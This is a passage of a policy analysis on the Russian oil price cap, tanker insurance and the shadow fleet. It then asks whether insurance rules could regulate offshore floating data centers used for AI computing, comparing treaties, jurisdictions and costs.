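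Their result is less conclusive than it looks, because they chose α to make the model match the observed prices. Anything else that lowered the price, including a premium for sanctions risk, would be counted as bargaining power. They acknowledge that the model alone shows only that bargaining power could explain the discount.

The transport figure has a similar problem. Freight from the Baltic to India fell from $17 a barrel in March to about $9 by the early summer of 2023, although the distance was the same. Part of the March price therefore came from a shortage of tankers or from owners charging more for risky cargoes, and the cap may have contributed to those higher charges.

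India's import records allow a rough check. India paid on average $3 a barrel more for Urals than for other oil from 2018 to early 2022, and $6 less for the rest of 2022, so it had already gained $9 a barrel before the embargo or the cap began. Everything that changed afterwards, including any extra bargaining power the formal embargo gave India, accounts for the remaining $8 or so of the unexplained $17. These figures are consistent with a cap effect of a few dollars a barrel or none.

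Russia's total loss was large, whatever the cause. India was buying 2.1 million barrels a day and China 1.9 million, and the discount on ESPO had grown by about $12 a barrel. If all of China's purchases were ESPO, Russia was losing about $90 million a day on sales to the two countries, compared with selling at its prewar discounts.

### Customs records and the Pacific ports

In *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues used Russian customs records instead of agencies' price estimates. The records list individual transactions, as their VoxEU column explains. The researchers found that Russia had redirected its crude from Europe to India, China and Turkey but earned substantially less from it.

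Kilian and colleagues found broadly the same discounts in a related study's customs data as in data from Argus and Platts, so faulty price estimates probably don't explain the result. But customs records contain only the price that the exporter declared. If a trading company under the same control resold the oil for more, the extra money wouldn't appear in them. Both groups of researchers agree that Europe's refusal to buy Russian oil reduced Russia's revenue, but Kilian and colleagues think the customs study misjudged the size of the loss because it did not remove ordinary swings in the world oil price. After removing those swings, they estimate that the shortfall in crude revenue peaked at 36% in June 2022, half a year before the cap.

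Crude exports from Russia's Pacific ports come closest to a test of the price cap separate from the embargo. They already went mostly to Asia, so the embargo changed their route much less, but the same cap of $60 a barrel applied. ESPO crude still sold above $60 throughout 2023. Kilian and colleagues take this as a sign that the cap had little effect there, and note that Western-insured tankers carried only 12% of the oil in June 2023.

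Tankers with International Group cover had carried a larger share earlier in the year, about 43% of Pacific crude in January and February 2023 and about a third in March, according to monthly data from Dodonov and colleagues. Some of this oil was exempt from the cap, and some buyers may have received a discount that doesn't show in the average price. The rest must have travelled with false attestations. The Pacific evidence suggests that sellers escaped the cap partly by breaking the rules in early 2023, and only later mainly by using ships without that cover.

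*Charting the Uncharted*, by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and co-authors, uses machine learning on tracking data to estimate how much crude moves on tankers that switch off their location signals. The aim is to measure how much sanctioned oil reaches the market unrecorded and how this affects the economies of the United States, Europe and China, so the paper doesn't estimate what Russia earned per barrel. It is mainly a warning that official trade figures can show a fall in export volumes that didn't happen. Tankers that switch off their signals are also a different group from the shadow fleet, because a tanker with a London insurer can switch off its signal and many shadow tankers leave theirs on.

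### The case for a larger effect

Catherine Wolfram, an MIT economist who helped design the cap at the US Treasury, thinks Kilian and colleagues underestimate it. *Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil* (Wolfram 2024) argues that the cap works through risk as well as through the limit itself. An insurer that can't see a cargo's price might be penalized if the attestation is false, so it charges more, and buyers then offer less for the oil. This could cost Russia money even when Urals sells for $44.

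She cites a Bloomberg report that put the premium at $7 to $9 a barrel in April 2024. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, in *Response to “Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil”*, reply that this figure was the whole cost of freight and insurance. They also call the idea of a premium contradictory, because there is no risk if the price is verifiably below the cap, and nobody can enforce the cap if nobody can verify the price. This second argument is too simple, because a government can demand records that an insurer never sees and penalise the insurer for a price it could not check.

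Still, the premium seems to have been small when it could be measured. In August 2026, Aframaxes carrying Russian crude earned a little over $1 a barrel in extra freight, and by October Suezmaxes in that trade earned less than the global index.

Wolfram's better evidence is that the discount has varied. A one-time embargo shouldn't make India's bargaining power rise and fall, yet the discount widened when governments introduced the cap and again when they tightened enforcement. Kilian and colleagues answer that Russia depended less on Indian and Chinese buyers as the shadow fleet grew, and that freight became cheaper. That explains why the discount shrank in 2023 but not why it widened again. Wolfram also points out that discounts on refined products grew after February 2023, even though India and China are net exporters of them and so gained little bargaining power. But the EU's embargo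 on these products began at the same time and could have caused those discounts by itself.

The dispute is partly about what to compare the cap with. Kilian and colleagues compare it with an embargo that leaves Western insurance freely available, which Wolfram says was never an option. The EU had already agreed to ban the insurance altogether. She estimated that losing half of Russia's oil, or 5% of world supply, would have raised the world price by about 50%. Russia would then have sold half as much oil at one and a half times the price, and kept three quarters of its revenue. If demand had been half as responsive to price as she assumed, the price would have doubled and Russia would have lost no revenue. Kilian and colleagues agree that the cap helped prevent a price surge by softening the ban, but deny that it then lowered the price Russia received.

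### India, China and the later sanctions

Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model India and China as one player that can side with the sanctioning countries, side with Russia or act purely in its own interest. They fit the model to 2021 trade in Russian crude and find that siding with Russia best matches the later trade flows and discount. In that case, the sanctions cost Russia 0.87% of its welfare in the model. The sanctions could have cost Russia up to 1.45%, or about 70% more, if India and China had acted purely in their own interest, and up to 2.15% if the two countries had joined the sanctions.

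The model represents sanctions as tariffs and leaves out insurance, so it can't estimate what the cap added. It does support the view that the discount depended heavily on India and China, which were outside the coalition. Like the model of Kilian and colleagues, it implies that the two countries used only part of their power over Russia.

The effect of sanctions on producers is easier to isolate because they came almost three years after the embargo. Before the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, Indian refiners were buying Urals at about $3 a barrel below the North Sea benchmark. Within weeks the discount had grown to as much as $7, according to Forbes Ukraine (2025), citing Reuters. The EU and UK had last cut the price cap in early September, so it is unlikely to have caused the change. The sanctions targeted the sellers of the oil and did not depend on who insured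 the ship.

### One barrel from the world price to the exporter

The first column below uses the prices that Kilian and colleagues report for March 2023. The other columns assume a world price of $90, the $7 discount of November 2025, $10 for freight, $1 for all insurance, an extra $5 for using a shadow tanker, and the European cap of $44.10.

| Dollars per barrel | March 2023 | Western insurance, honest price | Western insurance, false price | Shadow tanker |
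|---|---|---|---|---|
| World price | 78.29 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| Buyer's discount | −16.48 | −7.00 | −7.00 | −7.00 |
| Freight and insurance | −17.46 | −11.00 | −11.00 | −11.00 |
| Extra cost of shadow shipping | – | – | – | −5.00 |
| Extra discount to meet the cap | – | −27.90 | – | – |
| Exporter receives | 44.35 | 44.10 | 72.00 | 67.00 |

The exporter receives almost the same amount in the first two columns, but for different reasons. In March 2023, freight and the buyers' discount reduced the amount the exporter received, and the cap required no further reduction. In the second column, the cap transfers almost $28 from the exporter to the refinery. The exporter can avoid this loss by using a shadow tanker for $5 or by lying about the price, which costs nothing if undetected.

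The insurance premium itself hardly matters. For the 60,000-ton tanker, the International Group's reinsurance costs less than one cent a barrel. Even if the club charged ten times as much for its own share of the risk, P&I cover would cost less than ten cents a barrel. War-risk insurance can cost several dollars a barrel, but that is because of attacks on shipping.

The same method gives a rough estimate of what the insurance rules cost Russia in one month. In July 2026 shadow tankers carried about 2.8 million barrels of crude a day, so an extra $5 a barrel came to $14 million a day. Tankers with Group cover carried another 1.3 million barrels a day. If exporters had honestly sold all of that oil at the cap, about $13 below July's average price, they would have given up a further $17 million a day. Russia's oil exports earned $13.8 billion that month, according to Dodonov and colleagues,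 so the rules cost it between 3% and 7% of that revenue, depending on how many sellers told the truth about their prices. Even 3% may be too high, since some of the $5 is due to sanctions on individual ships.

### Whether the cost of the fleet counts as a success

Wolfram cites an estimate that Russia spent nearly $8 billion on the shadow fleet, and asks why it would have done so if the cap had no effect. Russia can't buy weapons with money it has paid to a Greek shipowner for an old tanker. Figures from Wachtmeister and colleagues imply that the sum is about an eighth of Russia's yearly military spending before the war, though Russia now spends far more.

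Kilian and colleagues accept that the cap probably led Russia to buy some tankers, but they don't attribute the whole $8 billion to it. About 80 of the ships belonged to Sovcomflot, the state shipping company, which had lost access to Western services before the cap began. Russia would have needed more tankers anyway, because the voyages to Asia were longer and the war had driven commercial ships out of the Black Sea. They also note that Sovcomflot controls only about 30% of the shadow tankers and owners in many other countries operate the rest.

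That last point is weaker than it seems, because foreign owners expect to recover the price of a ship through freight. Russian exporters gradually pay for some of those tankers too. When the owner is Russian, the freight stays in the country, including some that would previously have gone to Greek companies.

The stronger objection is that the fleet pays for itself. In July 2026 an exporter who used a shadow tanker earned about $8 a barrel more than one who honestly kept to the cap, even after paying the extra $5. On 2.8 million barrels a day, that would repay the fleet's $8 billion cost in about a year. At October's oil price, it would take less than two months. Most of the ships are too old to have much resale value, but they may earn back their cost several times over before they are scrapped.

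The tanker purchases therefore cost Russia money in 2022 and 2023, when Urals was often below the cap and the new ships brought in little extra. If the aim was to drain money from Russia early in the war, this was a modest success. But the purchases were a failure for a policy meant to hold down revenue for years, because they gave Russia a way to escape the cap when oil became expensive. Wolfram herself regrets that governments did not ban tanker sales to Russia at the start, which she thinks would have been straightforward.

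### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas fell by 22% in the first eleven months of 2025, Forbes Ukraine reported. The average oil price used to calculate taxes fell from $68.30 to $57.30 a barrel over the same period, and the rouble rose from 91.7 to 81.1 to the dollar. The price of a barrel in roubles therefore fell by 26%, which is enough to explain the whole decline in revenue. Sanctions may have caused part of the fall in the dollar price, but the stronger rouble's share of the revenue decline can be explained without them.

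Russia's oil and gas revenue in 2026 rose and fell with the war in the Gulf. In the first eleven months the budget received 7.21 trillion roubles from oil and gas, 10% less than a year earlier. Kommersant attributes the decline to low prices in January and February, before the war. November's receipts were 769 billion roubles, 45% more than in November 2025. Companies pay these taxes on the previous month's price, and the taxable price of Urals in October was $101.50 a barrel, compared with $53.70 a year earlier. The price dropped to $70.82 in November, so December's receipts should be lower.

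Russia earned $21.15 billion from oil exports in October 2026, $8.33 billion more than a year earlier, although it exported 570,000 fewer barrels a day, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in Kommersant's *МЭА оценило объем нефтеэкспорта России в октябре почти в 7 млн баррелей* (2026). That works out to about $100 a barrel, up from $56. Higher prices added roughly $9.3 billion to the month's revenue, and lower volumes reduced it by about $1 billion. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) put revenue from all fossil fuels, including gas and coal, at €754 million a day, the highest since December 2022.

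Ukrainian attacks on refineries probably account for most of the lost volume. Exports of refined products were 790,000 barrels a day lower than in October 2025, while crude exports were 220,000 higher because Russia exported some of the crude it could no longer refine. At October's average price, the missing 570,000 barrels a day would have earned about $1.8 billion. Some of that loss came from Russia's own bans on fuel exports, imposed to prevent shortages at home.

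In August 2026, before the autumn rise in prices, Dodonov and colleagues forecast that Russia would earn $176 billion from oil exports that year if governments tightened sanctions and $196 billion if they enforced them weakly. Russia earned $158 billion in 2025. The $20 billion difference between the two forecasts reflects all oil sanctions, including those on ships and producers. In October alone, higher oil prices added almost half that amount to Russia's revenue.

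## What insurance an offshore computing platform needs

A tanker owner has to show insurance papers in port after port. A floating data center could stay at one mooring for its whole working life, so few officials would ask for its papers. It would also hold equipment worth far more than a tanker and its cargo, and most of its owner's insurance would protect that equipment rather than people ashore.

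### Data centers at sea in late 2026

No large floating data center was operating in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world’s first large floating data center* (2026). A small one has run for several years at Stockton, a river port in California. Its builders reused a 1970s barge hull, according to MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers*. The operator, Nautilus, has 6.5 megawatts of capacity there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*. In Japan, the shipping company NYK and four partners agreed to test a solar-powered data center on a floating berth off a pier in Yokohama, according to NYK's *Parties Sign MoU to Realize Offshore Floating Green Data Center* (2025).

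China has two underwater data centers. One, off the island of Hainan, has operated since December 2022 at a depth of more than 30 metres, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025). The other is at Lingang, ten kilometres off Shanghai, where a steel platform above the water holds the power equipment and a 1,950-ton underwater cabin holds the servers, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). The 24 MW that Mediasat describes as already in operation at Lingang is the planned total for two phases. The first phase has a capacity of only 2.3 MW, according to Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026), and Caixin Global reported in June that work on the second had not begun.

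The larger projects are still plans. Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL), another Japanese shipping company, wants to work with Kinetics, part of the power-ship operator Karpowership, to convert a ship of 9,731 gross tons into a floating data centre, according to SWZ|Maritime's *Kinetics and MOL to develop floating data centre platform* (2025). The South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries expects an order for two barges in Texas, but its American partner, Mousterian, must first sign a lease with a tenant, according to PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas*. In Singapore, Seatrium has designed a barge without engines that would be moored at a jetty, according to Bureau Veritas' *Seatrium's Floating Data Center* (2026). Two startups, Panthalassa in Oregon and Mocean Energy in Scotland, plan much smaller units powered by waves.

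| Developer | Planned capacity | Where it would be | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOL and Kinetics | 20–73 MW | Converted ship, at a site that suits the client | Operation planned for 2027 |
| Samsung Heavy and Mousterian | 2 × 50 MW | Riverbank in Texas | Basic design nearly complete, no construction order |
| Seatrium | 30 MW | Jetty | Approval in principle |
| Panthalassa | Up to 1 MW per unit | Far offshore, without moorings | Pilots planned for 2026 |
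| Mocean Energy | 0.5–1 MW per unit | Offshore | Concept |

Developers have published more about classification than about flags. ABS (2026), the American classification society, agreed in August to review Samsung's 50 MW design against its own rules and IMO regulations. It has also given a 200 MW design "approval in principle", an early judgement that it looks feasible. Insurers and banks will want to see a classification certificate before they commit money. Surveyors check things like the hull, moorings and fire safety, and have no reason to ask what the servers compute.

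There is no public evidence of a data center operating outside national jurisdiction. The Stockton barge and the Yokohama berth are in port, and both Chinese sites are in China's coastal waters. Lingang is ten kilometres offshore, less than half the width of a full territorial sea. None is large enough to train a frontier AI model. Lingang's servers support the development of Chinese language models, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts World's First Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026), but the largest clusters on land use hundreds of times as much power.

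Panthalassa's plan comes closest to a data center on the high seas. Its "nodes" are self-propelled buoys, 15 to 30 metres across at the surface, with a tube that reaches 50 to 80 metres down. Waves drive a turbine, seawater cools the chips and satellites carry the data, according to Latitude Media's *Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil?* (2026). The company plans to run its pilots in the Pacific off Oregon and Washington, and later fleets mainly in the Southern Hemisphere. Its first two prototypes had no computers. Panthalassa raised $140 million in May 2026 in a round led by Peter Thiel (Rogelberg, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*, 2026).

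Panthalassa says it is going to sea for the energy, and nothing suggests that it wants to escape regulation. ITPro's *Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier* reports that the company's pilots would do inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. A satellite link can carry questions and answers but is far too slow to join the chips on many nodes into one large training run. The trade magazine *Offshore* reports that Mocean also designed its units mainly for inference.

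The best-known plan to escape AI regulation at sea was fictional. In October 2023 Del Complex, a company invented by the American artist Sterling Crispin, announced barges in international waters. It said each barge would hold more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and be a sovereign state. Some technology websites covered it as a real venture. A real but much smaller attempt began in 2000, when HavenCo put servers on Sealand, an old sea fort off the English coast whose occupants claim independence. HavenCo found few customers and closed within a decade.

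### The types of insurance and who can demand them

The owner of a large platform would probably consider seven kinds of insurance, most of which also exist for ships or oil rigs.

| Insurance | What it pays for | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Damage during building, fitting-out and the tow to the site | Buyer, shipyard, lender |
| Hull and equipment | Loss of the structure, power plant or chips | Lender; lessor of the chips |
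| Lost income | Earnings lost while the owner repairs or replaces the platform | Lender |
| Liability to others | Injured crew, collisions, fuel spills, damaged quays | Lender, customer, port or coastal state; flag state for fuel spills |
| Wreck removal | Finding, marking and raising a sunken platform | Flag state, port or coastal state |
| Cables | Repairs to the platform's own cables, and claims from owners of other cables | Lender; owners of cables nearby, if they have a contract with the platform |
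| War risk | Attack, mines, seizure | Lender; lessor of the chips |

Construction insurance could be unusually expensive if the chips travel with the hull. According to Mediasat, the consultant Jabez Tan told Bloomberg that part of the appeal of a floating data center is that workers in Korea can fit out the server halls while an American port prepares the berth. If those workers also install the chips, a storm in the Pacific could destroy well over a billion dollars' worth on one barge. The owner can fly the chips over separately, but would lose some of the time saved.

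Lenders have the most influence over the other policies. A bank that finances a platform will usually want to be named as the payee in the hull policy, and will treat a lapse in cover as a default on the loan. A company that leases out the chips has the same interest, because someone else is holding its property at sea. In Japan, MUFG Bank belongs to a consortium planning data centers beside port quays and will evaluate their financing, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026). The bank can therefore ask for insurance before the design is settled.

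A customer can have as much influence over a platform's insurance as a bank. Samsung's Texas order depends on one large cloud company signing a lease, and that company could require almost any insurance as a condition of signing. It would care most about interruptions. Genco's *Floating Data Centers* treats uptime as the product the owner sells. But insurance against lost income pays the owner, so the customer would need a penalty clause or its own policy to recover anything.

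An owner who needs neither a loan nor an outside customer can do without most of this insurance. A large technology company or a government could buy the chips with its own money, use them itself and bear the loss if the platform sank. Nobody would then demand cover for the chips, the structure or lost income, and a state could insist only on some liability and wreck cover.

Even a liability policy may not cover damage to other people's cables. If a platform broke loose and dragged its anchors across a power cable, no treaty would require insurance for the damage. Finnish authorities believe the *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across one. Lingang also depends on two cables of its own, according to Zhang, and a passing trawler could shut it down by damaging them, even if the cabin were unharmed.

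War risk is harder to manage for a platform than for a tanker. Insurers can usually cancel war cover at a few days' notice. A tanker can leave the area in that time, but the operator of a barge without engines first has to find a tug and somewhere to take the barge.

A P&I club could provide the liability and wreck cover. It might do so at a fixed premium outside the International Group's pool, as clubs often do for offshore units, and the limit would then be far below the Group's limit for tankers. Either way, the policy would cover harm from operating the hull, but not harm from someone using a model on the servers to commit fraud or attack a computer network. Cyber and professional liability policies might cover some of that harm, but the shipping treaties don't require them, and proposals for compulsory AI insurance concern developers rather than hulls.

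### Which treaties apply to a platform

A platform that stores diesel for its own generators carries it as fuel rather than cargo, so its owner needs no certificate under the Civil Liability Convention.

The Bunkers Convention, however, probably applies to a floating platform of more than 1,000 gross tons. It defines a ship as any kind of seagoing vessel or seaborne craft, and it covers oil used for the ship's operation or propulsion. An owner who wanted to avoid the treaty would still have some arguments:

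- A barge that never leaves its mooring may not be "seagoing".
- Diesel that runs servers may not be for the operation of the ship, especially if a separate power ship burns it and sends the electricity across by cable.
- Liquefied natural gas is probably not oil in the treaty's sense. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung's design can use fuel cells that run on it.

A government can also exempt ships from the insurance requirement if they operate only in its territorial waters. No court has applied these rules to a floating data center.

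The amount of compulsory insurance depends on the size of the hull, not on how much fuel is on board. This matters little for a platform with a power cable from shore and a small reserve of diesel. On a platform without a cable, diesel generators would burn roughly 500 tons a day to run 100 MW of computing and its cooling. A month's supply would be about 15,000 tons, more than the two *Volgoneft* tankers wrecked in 2024 were carrying together. Diesel evaporates and disperses faster than the tankers' heavy fuel oil, so each ton would do less damage, but a large spill could still cost far more than the compulsory insurance covers.

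The Nairobi wreck convention fits a platform best. Its definition of a ship includes submersibles, floating craft and floating platforms, except platforms on location that are exploring for or producing seabed minerals, such as an oil rig over its well. A data center does neither, so if it floats and measures at least 300 gross tons, it should count as a ship. The owner would then have to remove the wreck if it is a hazard, along with anything that has fallen off it, such as containers of servers.

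Some countries don't let an owner limit its liability for removing a wreck, but the compulsory insurance is still limited. After a difficult salvage, the owner might owe $100 million while the treaty requires the insurer to pay less than a fifth of that. If the owner is a company with no other assets, the coastal state pays the rest.

A structure fixed to the seabed is probably outside all three treaties. At Lingang, according to Zhang, engineers lowered the platform's legs onto steel piles, so it resembles a bridge pier more than a ship, and its insurance requirements come from Chinese law. The Texas barges would also be outside the treaties, because the United States has not joined any of them. The United States requires a separate certificate for oil spills, but it exempts barges that have no engines and carry no oil as cargo or fuel. The Texas barges might be exempt if they kept no diesel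 on board.

### Territorial waters, the economic zone and the high seas

The distance from shore matters more than the wording of the treaties, because it determines which government can set conditions of its own.

| Location | Who has authority over the platform | Insurance a state can require |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) | Coastal state | Whatever it writes into the permit |
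| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) | Coastal state if the platform is an installation; mainly the flag state if it is a ship | Permit conditions for an installation; treaty certificates for a ship |
| High seas | Flag state | Treaty certificates, if the flag state has joined, and anything in its own law |

A government has nearly the same powers over a platform in its territorial sea as over a factory on land. The right of passage that protects tankers in Danish waters doesn't cover a platform, because passage means continuous movement. The government can demand $500 million of wreck cover, name the insurers it will accept, or ask for a cash deposit. It could also make inspection of the computers a condition of the permit, and then it wouldn't need insurers to check them.

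The Law of the Sea Convention gives the coastal state the exclusive right to authorise and regulate artificial islands in its economic zone, as well as installations built there for economic purposes. Selling computing is clearly an economic purpose. The owner's best reply is that the platform is a ship using its freedom of navigation, since the convention defines neither "ship" nor "installation". This argument would be hard to maintain for a barge that had been anchored for five years with a power cable to shore, but it is stronger for a self-propelled vessel that occasionally moves.

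The argument probably fails for a wave-powered node, because the convention also gives the coastal state rights over producing energy from water, currents and winds throughout the zone. Panthalassa's pilot deployments would therefore need American permission anywhere within 200 nautical miles of Oregon. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary law.

The Bunkers and Nairobi conventions deal with damage and wrecks in their members' waters, out to 200 nautical miles, but a platform registered in a member country such as Liberia would need their insurance certificates even on the high seas. If the owner registered the platform in a country that had joined neither treaty, port officials could ask for certificates only when it left the shipyard or called at a port in a member country. Once the platform was on site, the owner could let the insurance lapse,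 and no official would have an occasion to notice.

An owner who wants a lenient regulator doesn't need to go to the high seas, which begin 370 kilometres from most coasts, usually over very deep water. A permissive government could offer a mooring in its own harbour, with shore power and a fibre-optic cable, and ask for very little insurance. The mooring would also avoid the problems of access, telecommunications and independent power supply. According to MarineLink, these remain significant technical problems even for the offshore sites that NYK's consortium might build after its quayside ones.

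### What 100 megawatts would be worth

Suppose a company moors two barges at sea, each with 50 MW of computing, like those planned for Texas. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that rate, the two barges would hold about $3.5 billion worth of chips and related equipment.

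The structure, power and cooling for an average data center cost $10.7 million per MW in 2025, according to a figure from the property firm JLL cited by Latitude Media. This presumably excludes the chips, since they alone cost more than three times as much. At that rate, 100 MW would cost about $1.1 billion, and PortNews reports that Samsung hopes to build floating data centers for roughly the cost of one on land. A site in the open sea would need stronger hulls and moorings, but the hull is a small part of the total. Samsung recently sold a floating gas terminal for 484.8 billion won, or a little over $300 million, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy Industries Wins KRW 484.8 Billion Order*, and a data barge would not need the terminal's refrigerated tanks.

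The platform would therefore be worth about $4.6 billion, more than twice the price of the largest cruise ships. To recover the cost of the chips in five years and of everything else in twenty, the owner would need to earn about $750 million a year on top of running costs. Samsung says it can deliver a barge in as little as 12 months, so losing the barge and its chips would also cost the owner at least a year's income.

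The amount of compulsory insurance depends on tonnage, assumed here to be 20,000 gross tons per barge, more than twice that of MOL's ship. The limit for property claims is 1.51 million SDR for the first 2,000 tons and 604 SDR for each further ton, which comes to 12.4 million SDR (about $17 million) per barge.

| Insurance for the two barges | Amount | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and related equipment | $3.5 billion | Lender or lessor, if there is one |
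| Structure, power and cooling | $1.1 billion | Lender, if there is one |
| A year's lost income | $750 million | Lender, if there is one |
| Wreck removal, under the Nairobi convention | Up to $33 million | Flag state, port state |
| Fuel spills, under the Bunkers Convention | Up to $33 million | Flag state, port state |

The voluntary insurance comes to about $5.4 billion and the compulsory insurance to at most $67 million, a ratio of 80 to 1. An EU port could also ask for proof of about $100 million in general liability cover for the pair, but some of that would overlap with the other certificates.

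Different assumptions about the hull change the ratio, but the required insurance remains below the value of the chips. MOL's ship could hold about $2.6 billion worth of chips at its full 73 MW, and the two treaties together would require at most $17 million of insurance. MOL and Hitachi also plan to use retired ships. MOL says a former car carrier could provide 54,000 square metres of floor space, according to Maruccia in *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*. A car carrier might measure 60,000 gross tons, the same as the tanker from Athens, and would need up to $43 million of cover under each treaty.

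The value of the chips is the least certain figure, because it depends on their generation and falls quickly. If it halved in three years, the owner would need $1.75 billion less insurance, while the treaty amounts would stay the same. A lender would also have less reason to insist on full cover as the owner repaid the loan.

A fleet of Panthalassa's nodes would need a very different mix of insurance. The company estimates that a full-scale node costs $1 million to $1.5 million to make, before logistics and maintenance. At one megawatt each, a hundred nodes would hold the same $3.5 billion of chips as the two barges, or about $35 million per node. One storm or collision is unlikely to destroy many nodes, so a well-funded owner could replace the occasional loss out of revenue and buy no hardware insurance. However, a design fault might still disable a large part of the fleet at once.

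Such a fleet could need more compulsory insurance than the barges, because the limit is at least 1.51 million SDR per ship. If each node measured more than 300 gross tons, the hundred wreck certificates would total 151 million SDR, or about $200 million. But these nodes are the design best suited to the high seas, where an owner whose flag state is outside the treaty would need no certificates unless the nodes entered a member state's port for repair.

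## Whether an insurance requirement would deter offshore computing

No government has used insurance to control what an offshore platform computes, and nobody has built a platform large enough to try it on. The closest evidence comes from tankers, and some also comes from research on insuring AI on land, but applying either to a platform means arguing by analogy.

Suppose the governments behind the price cap told the insurers under their authority to cover a platform only if its owner let inspectors see what the computers were doing and followed the coalition's rules on AI. An owner who had planned to break those rules could follow them, stay on land or operate offshore without the insurance.

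### Tankers and platforms compared

The tanker column below describes what happened after 2022. The platform column is an untested analogy.

| Link | Tanker | Offshore platform |
|---|---|---|
| How often it must show a certificate | At most port calls, or about 12 times a year between the Baltic and India | Perhaps once, when it leaves the shipyard |
| Who insures it | Twelve clubs with close to nine tenths of the world's tonnage | Many property insurers, each with a share of the risk |
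| What the insurer has to verify | The price of each cargo | What thousands of chips are computing, which can change daily |
| What the owner gains by going without | The gap between the market price and the cap, less extra costs | The value of computing that the rules forbid |
| Whether a state stands behind it | Russia reinsures the ships and India accepts the cover | No state has offered |

Port officials get about 60 chances in five years to turn away a tanker on the Baltic–India route, but perhaps only one to stop a computing barge. So port officials alone could hardly enforce an insurance requirement against an offshore computing platform.

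The two barges in the earlier example would need about $5.4 billion of voluntary cover, which is a lot even for the world's largest insurers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the largest property and casualty policies in the low billions, and thinks no company has assembled more than $20 billion in total. Dozens of insurers and reinsurers would therefore have to share the risk, and many of them are in London, Zurich, Munich or Bermuda. The coalition would have real influence over full cover, as it did for tankers. But an owner can buy less than full cover, and a platform has no cargo buyer who insists on a billion-dollar policy.

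Verification looks harder than it was for oil. An outsider can compare a declared oil price with published ones, but has no such benchmark for computing. A surveyor could count the chips and read the power meter, but the operator might use the same chips to serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. To tell the difference, the surveyor would need access to the software and its logs, and proof that the operator had not altered them.

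Nobody can observe the gain from going without insurance, because no market sets a price for escaping AI regulation. The gain presumably rises with the strictness of the rules on land, just as a tanker owner gained more when the oil price was far above the cap. Few owners would go to sea to avoid a safety report, but if the coalition banned a valuable kind of training, being able to do that training offshore could be worth more than the platform.

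### What would hold a platform back

The best reason to expect an insurance requirement to deter offshore computing is the cost of the equipment. The two barges and their chips would be worth $4.6 billion, and one fire or storm could destroy half of it. Most companies would have to borrow to build such a platform, and a bank would not lend against chips at sea without insurance. The buyer of an old tanker could earn back the $17 million price within a year or two, whereas a platform owner would need at least five years.

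A platform without a power cable also needs regular deliveries of fuel. The ships that bring it have to call at ports even if the platform never does, and they need insurance too. Governments could forbid these ships to serve a platform that has no insurance certificate. The EU's listing of ships that refuel shadow tankers is a precedent.

Replacing the chips would also cost the owner about $700 million a year if they last five years. Very few companies design or make the most advanced chips, so a government with authority over those companies could cut off the supply. The platform would keep running, but its chips would fall further behind those on land each year. The platform might also need a fibre-optic cable, and the government at the other end would have to let it come ashore.

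Finally, operators can't hide a platform the way they can hide a tanker, by changing its name or switching off its tracking signal during a voyage. The platform stays at the same mooring, where satellites can photograph it for years.

These constraints would exist without an insurance rule. A government that can stop a chip delivery could demand an export licence and an inspection instead of an insurance certificate. The certificate would mainly help suppliers, who could check one document instead of judging the platform for themselves. An insurer's surveyors could also visit places where the government has no officers.

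### Why some owners would go ahead

A rich company or a government can absorb the loss of a platform, so withholding insurance would hardly hurt it. A government can also give the platform's operator a certificate, a flag and a mooring.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a stronger claim about what insurance can stop. It opens with the 2012 ban on insuring Iranian oil and argues that, for many businesses, an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited. This is true of a company that needs a bank and ordinary customers. But the Iranian case is weaker evidence than CSIS suggests, because Japan and India replaced the cover themselves when they wanted the oil.

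Owners could also hide the computing behind several companies. One might own the barge and lease space to a second, which rents chips to a third based in another country. The insurer deals with the barge owner, who holds a signed statement from the tenant, who holds one from the customer. If the customer lies and then dissolves its company, everyone else can say they followed the procedure. The same weakness let a trader in Dubai misstate the price of an oil cargo.

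The lender's influence also fades as the owner repays the loan. Old chips can still run models, so a platform that was fully insured at first could later operate without any insurance.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurers can make their customers safer without a government order, because they lose money when something goes wrong. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, made the best-known case for relying on this in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argued that in some areas insurers are better than governments at collecting the information needed for safety standards, and already do more of the regulating. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, adds that government regulators are not paid for performance.

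According to CSIS, American fire underwriters, for example, founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most state and local governments now adopt the model codes that it and a similar body write. American Nuclear Insurers is a closer comparison for an offshore computing platform. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find.

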